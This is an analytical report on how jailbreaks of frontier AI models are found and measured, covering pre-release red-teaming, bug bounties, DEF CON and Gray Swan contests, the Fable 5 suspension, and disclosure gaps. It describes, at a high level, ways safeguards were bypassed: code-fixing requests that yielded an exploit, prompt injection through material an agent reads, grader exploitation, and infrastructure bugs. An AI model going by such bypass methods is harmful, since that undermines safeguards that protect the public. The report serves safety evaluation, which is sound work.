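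OpenAI then attacked the complete system in three ways. It replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing, and none of the cyber ones led to a qualifying exploit on the ExploitBench benchmark. It tried systematic variations on established attacks, which also produced no successful exploits. Finally, it searched for new techniques, found additional jailbreaks that got the system to help develop exploits, and added mitigations for them. OpenAI counted about 200,000 GPU hours for one part of this effort, but that figure excludes the attacking models' computation, so it can't be compared directly with the 700,000 hours used on GPT-5.6.

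Four private red-teaming organisations also tested Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. Once again, one group of testers succeeded where others failed, though this time the successful group was OpenAI's own. Its testers could often read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which may explain their success. The criteria may also have differed. A private team's jailbreak counted only if it unlocked behaviour that OpenAI's policies block, and OpenAI then checked how much of the model's ability remained. OpenAI doesn't say whether the jailbreaks its own testers found would have met the same criteria.

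The card's account of jailbreak testing lists no search by UK AISI, which had broken GPT-5.6 in every round. The absence of the tester with the best record makes the private teams' clean result harder to interpret. The institute's future access is also uncertain. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending a US review. The minister said in October that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

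SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra's safeguards on a set of biology requests. The safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the share of benign requests they allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. The answers to the roughly 17% of requests they failed to refuse aren't all dangerous, since SecureBio noted in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that non-refusals can vary a good deal in risk.

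The improvement didn't fully carry over to the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports "regressions in jailbreak resistance". OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse, a change thezvi considers a partial fix.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a related lapse. SecureBio received access on 26 October and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. With the biology classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening, whereas earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. Variants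 with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so someone testing only the finished product would not have seen that the early variant rarely refused without the classifiers.

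## What bounties, contests and public events found

Bounties and contests bring in hundreds of people from outside the small expert teams, including some who try things an expert wouldn't bother with. Anthropic has published the most detail about its own exercises, including one that the attackers won.

### None in 4,720 hours, one in 3,700

Sharma and colleagues ran a private bounty on an early version of their classifiers, and about 800 people applied. Applicants described their experience with jailbreaking and answered open-ended questions, and a Claude model scored the answers for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic invited 405 people, and 183 of them became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Most of those invited had tried jailbreaking before, and some were full-time bounty hunters.

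Participants had two months to find a single method that got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer all ten forbidden questions. An automated grader checked each answer against a list of details that a model without safeguards usually gave, and passed answers that scored at least half as well as that model's. Participants learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once.

Participants submitted 113 reports. The team removed those that were invalid, off-topic or superseded and analysed the remaining 85. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail the unguarded model gave, but no report that the team accepted answered all ten. When the team required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. Anthropic still paid $95,000, because the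 rewards rose with the number of questions answered.

The team didn't count one report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak, because it had benefited from a bug. The bug let through up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the output classifier had flagged it, so the classifier itself had worked. Excluding the report is fair in a test of classifiers, but an attacker wouldn't care which part of the system had failed. The version tested also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so nobody would have released it as it stood.

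The partial successes were probably less serious than the scores suggest. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports mostly exploited the grader, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by getting a very long answer that scored points for its length.

The figure of 4,720 hours is an estimate, because usage logs record when someone sent a query but not how long they spent thinking about it. The team divided time into equal blocks and counted a participant as working throughout any block in which they sent a query. For example, someone who sent queries at 10:02, 10:05 and 10:40 would be credited with half an hour using 15-minute blocks, or an hour using one-hour blocks. To choose the block length, the team paid participants $50 each to report their hours. It picked the length that best reproduced the total from 69 replies, then applied it to everyone's logs.

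To find the margin of error, the team resampled the replies many times, then checked the resulting ranges against respondents they had held back. The ranges were much too narrow. To contain the reported total 90% of the time, the team had to use a range that should in theory have contained it 99.9% of the time, which ran from 3,242 to 7,417 hours. The team warns that respondents may have exaggerated their hours, which this range doesn't account for. The central estimate equals about 26 hours per active participant, or three hours a week.

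Anthropic ran a separate public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anyone could try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one after another. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and roughly 3,700 hours. Its chart also shows 339 people passing the first question, so the count may leave out people who tried and failed. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

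Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days of Anthropic's public demonstration, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000. If it had closed the demonstration two days earlier, it would have reported that nobody had passed all eight levels.

The demonstration doesn't show that its system was weaker than the one in the private bounty. Suppose universal jailbreaks were equally hard to find in both, and that one turned up somewhere in the combined 8,420 hours. The chance that it would fall in the demonstration is

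3,700 ÷ 8,420 ≈ 44%

So zero finds in one exercise and one in the other is about what equal robustness would produce. The exercises also differed in their questions and conditions. In the demonstration, the grader quickly told people whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In ordinary use, it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses those people found.

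### Four versions of a defence

Cunningham and colleagues tested four successive classifier systems in similar bounties, with top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000. They set eight questions and counted a jailbreak as "high-risk" if it drew answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million queries |
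|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage version with a cheap first screen | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final version, with a linear probe as the screen | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

Four of the 13 jailbreaks against the oldest design got the model to answer all eight questions at the half-detail threshold. The people who found these four reported taking an average of 27 hours. One jailbreak did the same against the whole-exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none did against the final version.

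This looks like convergence, but the counts are small. If finds arrive independently and the final version were exactly as weak as the oldest, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average. The Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, then gives the chance of seeing one or none:

e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12

So a result this good would happen by chance about one time in eight. If the final version were only as strong as the two-stage one, the expected number would be 1.7, and one or none would occur nearly half the time. The final version may well be the strongest of the four, but the bounty is weak evidence for that.

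The number of queries is also an imperfect measure of effort. The final system received 198,000 queries over an estimated 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute, so many of them must have been small variations or the output of a script. If participants automate more of their work, finds per query can fall even if the system is no harder to break. The bounties also changed. From the two-stage system onward, Anthropic replaced half the questions, gave participants the old questions with their grading lists, and moved money from narrow jailbreaks to universal ones.

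The two-stage system provides the clearest evidence about bounties. In more than half a million queries, bounty hunters found no jailbreak that got the system to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. However, Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that a few expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. This supports the missed-failures reading, at least for anyone who would treat a bounty that found no universal jailbreak as sufficient.

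In February 2026, UK AISI reported an automated attack that succeeded where thousands of hours of human effort had almost entirely failed. GPT-Red similarly outperformed human red-teamers at prompt injection.

### Two summers at DEF CON

DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas, held its first generative red-team event at DEF CON 31 in 2023, where attendees could attack language models from several developers. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a critique of the practice, includes the event among six case studies. In the other five, a company organised the testing of its own model, so an event run by an outside party was unusual at the time.

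*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the second event in much more detail. Over two days at DEF CON 32, 495 participants examined OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which the organisers had paired with a filter called WildGuard. The organisers deliberately wrote documentation containing claims that the model could not meet. To win money, a participant had to show that the model broke one of those claims in a way that mattered. Participants filed 200 reports, and the judges paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

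The judges wanted evidence of systematic failure, such as a whole type of request that got past the filter. Most participants submitted single prompts that had worked once, and the judges sent most reports back at the first review. The judges had a log of every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't show only the attempts that had worked.

During the first day, a $50 prize was created for interesting single prompts, with $500 reserved for systematic failures. Participants then found that they could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so by the end of the day the judges had stopped paying for single jailbreaks. A security engineer who had relied on these payments was frustrated, but after several talks with the judges he learned to demonstrate general failures. He left with $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid.

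An hourly count of jailbreaks would have risen and fallen with the prize rules, even though the model stayed the same. While reading the reports, the judges also discovered that when WildGuard flagged something, it only instructed OLMo to refuse. They had expected stricter blocking. The participants didn't know about this setting, but it made jailbreaks easier, and many of their reports reflected it.

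The crowd had encountered a mistake in how the organisers connected two components, much as Anthropic's bounty hunters had benefited from a bug. Cunningham and colleagues also found infrastructure bugs that worked as jailbreaks. People attacking a complete system will find faults like these, which someone testing only the classifier would miss.

### Sixty-two thousand successes

Gray Swan's agent contest ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with a $171,800 prize pool and sponsorship from UK AISI and several leading developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times.

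The models in this contest acted as agents, carrying out tasks with simulated tools, and contestants succeeded by getting one to break the rules of its job. In one of the 44 scenarios, an assistant had to keep patients' medical records private, and a contestant had to get it to disclose another person's. Automated judges first decided whether an attack had succeeded, and experts from the UK and US government institutes heard appeals. The contestants repeatedly got every model to break its rules and achieved every target behaviour.

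About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. Contestants succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when they talked to the agent directly, and in 27.1% when they used prompt injection through material the agent would read. A contest that allowed only direct conversation would have made the same agents look several times safer.

The team then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. Most models broke the rules in nearly all scenarios within 10 to 100 tries. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too. A developer can therefore use a contest on one model to find likely weaknesses in others, especially models from the same company, which tended to share weaknesses.

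This overlap also means that the 62,000 successes represent far fewer than 62,000 separate weaknesses. Zou and colleagues found clusters of nearly identical attacks that worked across many scenarios with minimal changes. Several prizes rewarded the number or speed of successes, so contestants had an incentive to reuse a working template. OpenAI's o3 joined the contest late, and the team suspects that this inflated the success rate against it. This is likely because contestants by then had weeks of practice and attacks that worked elsewhere.

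All these models are several generations old, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest, but the contrast with Anthropic's exercises is still useful. Contestants succeeded tens of thousands of times in a month, while participants in Anthropic's exercise found a single universal jailbreak in a week. The contestants could win with any one of many rule violations, most of them much less serious than help with a chemical weapon. Anthropic's participants needed detailed answers to eight questions from a system built to block exactly those answers. The difference in how success was defined probably explains more of the gap than any difference in skill between the two groups.

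### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has offered money for universal jailbreaks in biology since July 2025, under terms given in *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). In July 2026, it turned the GPT-5.5 programme into a continuing private one and doubled the top reward (OpenAI, 2026).

| Model | Questions | Top reward | Testing period |
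|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 | From 29 July 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 | From 16 September 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 | Applications from 23 April 2026, testing to 27 July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 | Not announced | $50,000 | Continuing from July 2026 |

The first three programmes each required one prompt that got the model to answer every question from a fresh chat. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the prompt also had to avoid setting off moderation. This was a stricter test than Anthropic's, where participants could earn more for each extra question answered. For the ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI also offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten questions answered using several prompts. OpenAI dropped that prize for GPT-5.5, leaving only smaller awards at its discretion.

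OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the outcome of any of these bounties, and participants sign non-disclosure agreements. Outsiders don't know how many people took part, how long they spent or whether anyone won. The larger reward doesn't show whether anyone won either. OpenAI might have raised it because nobody had claimed the smaller one, or because people had and the company wanted more of what they found.

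OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra doesn't give any bounty results either. OpenAI also has a public bounty for safety problems, such as attackers taking control of an AI agent. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026), this bounty excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles through the private campaigns.

The biology bounties add no public evidence for either reading, because outsiders can't tell whether they found ten universal jailbreaks or none. They may still have helped OpenAI a great deal.

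### What a crowd is paid to find

Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, was disappointed in February 2025 that Anthropic's private bounty asked for a single universal jailbreak. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic would presumably reply that a weapons project needs answers to most of its questions. The bounty also paid for partial results, and Sharma and colleagues published how many questions each report answered, which addresses much of his objection. The objection applies more strongly to OpenAI's terms, under which a participant with a partial jailbreak can't know in advance whether it will earn a reward.

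Requiring an answer to every question also gives the hardest question a lot of influence over the result. In Anthropic's private bounty, more than 30 reports got an adequate answer to the easiest question, but only four got one to the hardest. Replacing the hardest question with an easier one could have changed the result from no universal jailbreak to one, with no change to the system. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would actually need answered. That seems right, though identifying those questions requires expertise in the weapon.

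The pass mark can also affect what a bounty finds. Anthropic paid its bounty hunters once an answer reached half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to look for anything better. Sharma and colleagues accept that larger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. For later systems, Anthropic added a 5% bonus for each answer that reached three-quarters of the unguarded level, a fairly small reward for what could be much more work.

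Crowds are useful partly because attackers vary so much in ability. Only four entrants passed the whole of Anthropic's demonstration. A developer that invites several hundred people is more likely to include someone exceptional, and adding new people improves those odds more than keeping the same people for longer. Total hours don't reflect this, because most of them come from people who were unlikely to succeed. A developer that wants to know whether its easy failures have run out would learn more from the results of its best few attackers than from the total hours.

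An exceptional jailbreaker usually isn't a chemist or a virologist. Anthropic chose its participants for effort, skill at jailbreaking and ethics. People without scientific training often can't tell whether an answer is correct, so they rely almost entirely on the grader's verdict. This may be why so many of the best reports exploited the grader. A specialist could recognise a useful answer that the grader had failed, or a useless one that it had passed. OpenAI invited people with experience in chemical and biological risk as well as in red-teaming, so its bounties could have shown how much that expertise adds.

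## Jailbreaks reported after release, and those that go unreported

In June 2026, a dispute over a jailbreak reported after release took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market for about 18 days.

### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only a small group of trusted organisations got Mythos 5, for defensive work, and Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that its own teams, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had together attacked those safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

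Two days after the launch, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had got past the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relies largely on unnamed sources, reports that Amazon called on Thursday night and that at least five other companies had called officials by Friday morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 pm and used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone that evening.

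Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives the most detailed outside description of Amazon's finding. Its author, the security expert Katie Moussouris, had read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. The researchers gave the model code containing flaws, some already known and some planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and the researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the fixes. Moussouris called this ordinary defensive work and denied that it was a bypass. But Kahn (2026) pointed out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker might be able to use the same process to look for flaws.

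Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and non-universal, and the published descriptions fit that. It first mentioned only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June, it added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Exploit development is on the company's list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, so this result arguably went beyond the safety margin of mostly harmless requests. But every other model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If that's right, an attacker would have gained almost nothing from it.

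Other parts of the story are still only allegations. The Hacker News (2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the jailbreak. Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Both accounts could be true if Amazon had told Anthropic first and Anthropic had thought the finding too minor to act on, but Kahn found it unclear when Amazon made contact. Amazon's reason for running the tests is also unclear. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* cites a Politico source who suggested that the government had asked Amazon for feedback. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had no obvious reason to want to damage the company.

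Few people checked the finding independently. Moussouris wrote in mid-June that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. Anthropic had chosen her, though she told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, but Moussouris says her fellow signatories hadn't read the paper, so the letter is better evidence about what other models can already do than about what Amazon found. The government's reaction isn't a good measure of severity either, because its relations with Anthropic were already hostile. The Pentagon had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Reuters).

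The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls four days later. In a letter that Reuters saw, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for its models and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, though Anthropic gave no figure for this. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been wrong that a block was impossible, but the classifier does seem to have made the model worse for defenders, as she predicted.

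This well-known case is weaker evidence about testing than it may seem. The testers who found nothing were looking for universal jailbreaks, and Amazon's wasn't one. Anthropic had also said at launch that it didn't expect any model to be fully robust. A narrow jailbreak within three days was therefore likely under both the missed-failures and convergence readings. The repair took less than three weeks, which is consistent with convergence, but Anthropic had an unusually strong reason to hurry because its main product was off the market.

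### Thirty minutes, two days

Other public claims come with less evidence. AIM Intelligence, a company in Seoul, announced in a press release, *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes* (2026), that it had jailbroken Anthropic's then-strongest model half an hour after the model's release and obtained detailed instructions for chemical and biological weapons. The company didn't say how many requests it tried, how many succeeded or whether a specialist had checked the answers, and it mentioned no outside confirmation. The service that distributed the press release disclaims responsibility for its accuracy.

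AIM Intelligence sells automated red-teaming and guardrails, so it profits if customers think models are unsafe without them. It also names OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, among its partners and clients. Still, UK AISI has broken every system it attacked, so a skilled team could well have broken this one. But no one can tell from the release whether the jailbreak was universal or whether the answers would have helped an attacker.

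Pliny the Liberator's disputed screenshots of Fable 5 appeared less than 48 hours after its launch. They covered cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful assistance. The definition is reasonable, but Anthropic was applying it to its own product.

Screenshots aren't enough to verify a reported jailbreak. They don't show how many attempts failed, and most readers can't judge whether an answer goes beyond what's in a textbook. They may not show which model wrote the answer either, because Fable 5's system passes blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A full transcript would allow a proper check, but publishing it would spread the method.

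Pliny can build a reputation with such claims. Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026) describes a Discord community of more than 20,000 members, financial support from the investor Marc Andreessen and past work with OpenAI on its defences. It also cites a report in Time that Pliny started publishing after several companies ignored private warnings. If so, Pliny made some claims public because private reporting had failed.

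Disputed claims can quickly become accepted as fact. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026), a post on a well-known security blog, states that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". Anyone who later uses such posts to count jailbreaks will treat this one as settled.

Even when a claim is true, its speed can mislead, because people announce successes and rarely announce failures. Suppose that a model takes an average searcher 100 hours to break, with the same chance of success in every minute, and that 200 people start on it at the moment of release. (These numbers are invented.) The first success then comes after an average of

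100 hours ÷ 200 = 30 minutes

The public would read that someone jailbroke the model in half an hour, although a typical attacker would need more than two weeks of full-time work. The other 199 people wouldn't publicize their attempts. This bias makes jailbreaks look much easier to find than they are for most people, so the missed-failures reading seems stronger than it should.

### Two people, one approach

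In September 2025, a researcher at the training programme MATS was building tools to generate test data for monitoring AI agents and noticed that a prompt written for this purpose could become a universal jailbreak. Getting it to work reliably on one model took two or three hours. Within about three days, the researcher confirmed that it worked on three of four leading models. Pliny also developed a jailbreak based on much the same idea, which worked on GPT-5.2. The researcher says neither jailbreak came from the other.

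Independent rediscovery is some evidence for convergence. It also means an attacker could probably have found this weakness, so the developer couldn't safely leave it unfixed just because the person who reported it was trustworthy.

But one match is weak evidence of how many weaknesses remain. Each component of the researcher's prompt had already appeared in published work, so the two searches may not have been independent. People noticed the match because both finders went public. When two searchers find different things, nobody writes about the lack of overlap. Estimating the number of undiscovered failures requires full lists from both searchers, including the failures that only one of them found.

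### Finds that never become public

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes several reasons someone who finds a jailbreak may never tell the public, or even the developer.

One reason jailbreaks go unreported is that testers' contracts let the developer decide whether outsiders hear about them. People who join Anthropic's bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks may not disclose any of them, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent. OpenAI's terms cover "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

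Developers have a good reason for some of this secrecy. Attackers could use a published jailbreak before the developer blocks it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that posting a powerful one on social media is unsafe. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets the lowest score for how easily an attacker could obtain it. Secrecy may be justified even after a fix, because Timm and colleagues found that reworked versions of public jailbreaks can still succeed.

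These reasons justify hiding the prompts and the harmful answers, but not the fact that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was or how long the repair took, because an attacker can do little with that information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. Software security has long worked roughly this way, with embargoes of a few months.

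The contracts mostly make the case for convergence look stronger, because they hide successful attacks on models that then appear to have resisted attack. They also hide some evidence for convergence. If a developer had received twenty jailbreaks, each harder to find than the last, and had fixed them all, it would have strong evidence, but outsiders couldn't examine it. The contracts can also slow convergence, because when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, it is unclear whether someone who reports it to one company may warn the others.

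Some people who find jailbreaks have nowhere to report them. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the tools built into Google's product and found a thumbs-down button and a form for legal complaints, neither of which let them describe a jailbreak method. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

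A finder who gives up after such a reply leaves the model looking safer than it is, which makes the evidence for convergence look stronger than it is. Missing reporting channels also distort comparisons between companies. Since July 2026, Anthropic has let anyone report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with the company. Anthropic pays nothing for these reports, which may put off some skilled people. Even so, more jailbreaks may become public for Fable 5 than for a weaker model whose maker accepts no reports.

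Companies might also prefer not to know about a model's risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of those risks could later help people sue the model's developer for negligence. This gives a company a reason to leave a report unanswered, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no direct evidence that any company has done so for that reason.

When a developer receives a report, it usually grades the severity itself, often by criteria that outsiders can't see. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood red-teaming, so they have an incentive to grade low. Low grades would again make testing look closer to convergence than it is. People who find jailbreaks have an incentive to rate them as more severe, as AIM Intelligence's press release suggests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend an independent appeal, which would help counter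 both incentives.

Criminals have no reason to report the jailbreaks they find, and those jailbreaks matter most. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. Developers may catch some of this misuse through monitoring, and Anthropic now keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to investigate it. If attackers avoid detection, their jailbreaks go unrecorded, so a model may have no known misuse either because it is well defended or because its developer monitors it poorly.

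Publicly announced jailbreaks make any one searcher's chance of success look too high. Contracts, missing reporting channels and criminal secrecy keep other jailbreaks from being reported, which makes the number of working jailbreaks look too low. These distortions don't cancel out because they affect different quantities. A model could easily be harder to break than headlines suggest and still have more serious jailbreaks than anyone has published.

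Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to publish how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how severe they are and how long developers take to fix them. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released an early tool, FLARE-AI, that sends reports to CERT/CC, which has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. A clearinghouse's figures would still leave out searches that found nothing. Bounty organisers could supply some of that data, since their logs include people who tried and failed.

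## Time, access and model versions in testing before release

People may find some jailbreaks after a release only because the testing was rushed or the testers had a different version of the system. A developer could catch those by testing for longer and using the version it plans to release. If people would still find new jailbreaks after such testing, then jailbreaks are hard to find even with enough time and the right version.

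### Days and weeks

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety testing. Its sources were eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, a later reasoning model. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports testing periods of less than a week and quotes a tester who thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious.

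METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, said in February 2025 that it had received GPT-4.5 a week before release. Its work on o3 and o4-mini took 15 days, according to OpenAI's system card for the two models. METR still called that "a relatively short time" in a statement quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, and expected that more effort would have led to better performance from the models.

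| Model | Tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Testers described by the Financial Times | Six months |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | One week |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days of work |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Four private red teams | 36 days from first access to the system card |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | SecureBio | 22 days from first access to release |

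Testing windows seem to have grown again since 2025, but the rows aren't strictly comparable because METR was measuring what the models could do by themselves, while the private red teams were looking for jailbreaks. OpenAI has also shown that it can make time for testing. *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards.

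Short testing windows probably explain less about why jailbreaks persist than critics suggest. UK AISI found a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives a figure of five hours for biological misuse. An expert with a week to test could do either and still have most of the week left.

A short testing window interferes more with fixing a jailbreak than with finding one. The developer has to reproduce the jailbreak, change the safeguards, check that the change doesn't block too many honest users, and return the system to the testers to attack again. If each cycle takes a week (an invented figure), a one-week window leaves time for one repair but not for testers to attack it. A five-week window leaves time for five repairs, and testers can attack all but the last.

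### Search before and after release

However long a developer tests, most of the searching may still happen after release. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose that one in 100,000 of them spends an hour a week trying to jailbreak it:

1,200,000,000 ÷ 100,000 × 1 hour = 12,000 hours a week

The one in 100,000 is a guess for illustration. But even so small a share of people would put in more hours each week than Anthropic's private bounty hunters did in two months, even by the highest estimate of the hunters' effort.

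If 20 experts had tested the system full-time for the five weeks before release, they would have spent 4,000 hours on it. The public would pass that total on the third day of release.

Of course, most of those users would be amateurs repeating what they had read on a forum. Say that an hour of their time is worth a fiftieth of an expert's. The public then supplies the equivalent of 240 expert hours a week, and takes about 17 weeks to match the testers. Over six months it supplies 6,240. If jailbreaks turn up at a steady rate per expert hour, the share that turns up after release is

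6,240 ÷ (6,240 + 4,000) ≈ 61%

Most of the jailbreaks would therefore surface after release even if the testers were as skilled as anyone and made no mistakes. Doubling the testing period to ten weeks would be worthwhile, but would still leave 44% for the public to find.

The weakest assumption is that the rate stays steady, since repairs should reduce it and new attack methods could raise it. The discount could also be too large or too small, because one gifted amateur can matter more than thousands of ordinary ones. But the comparison still shows why the number of jailbreaks found after release is a poor measure of how well the developer tested.

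### Access as a substitute for time

Pre-release testers have an advantage over attackers that partly makes up for their small numbers. GPT-5.6's testers had grey-box access that OpenAI says real attackers would not have, including live classifier verdicts and the safety reasoner's reasoning.

A combination lock gives a rough idea of how much this helps. Suppose the lock has three wheels with ten positions each. Someone who learns only whether the lock has opened will need about 500 tries on average, while someone who can feel each wheel click into place can solve the wheels one at a time and will need about 17.

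An ordinary user trying to jailbreak a layered system is closer to the first person. The user sees that an attempt failed, but often can't tell which layer stopped it or whether the other layers would have let it through. A grey-box tester can see that an attempt got past one layer and failed at the next, and keep the part that worked.

Xander Davies, who works on safeguards at UK AISI, has said that people can find these jailbreaks without the extra access, only more slowly. That seems right, but how much more slowly could vary widely. In the lock example, feeling the clicks saves no work with one wheel, but cuts it about fivefold with two wheels and about thirtyfold with three. If a grey-box tester takes six hours, the same person with ordinary access might need 30 hours, which is less than a working week, or 180 hours, which is more than a month of full-time work. The difference depends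 on how many layers there are and how independently they fail.

Other differences make the conversion harder still:

- An attacker's failed attempts can lead to a ban, so the attacker may have to work slowly or keep opening new accounts. A tester working with the developer's permission presumably doesn't have this problem.
- The hours that returning testers spent learning OpenAI's policies and safeguards at earlier launches don't appear in the latest total.
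- An attacker has no deadline, and needs help with only one project. A tester has to find a method that works across the developer's whole list of requests.

The last of these favours the attacker, so we can't assume that a tester's time is always an underestimate of an attacker's. UK AISI's "within hours" result is good evidence that GPT-5.6 had universal jailbreaks that skilled people could find, but much weaker evidence of how long a criminal would need to find one.

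I would not conclude from this that testers should have less access.

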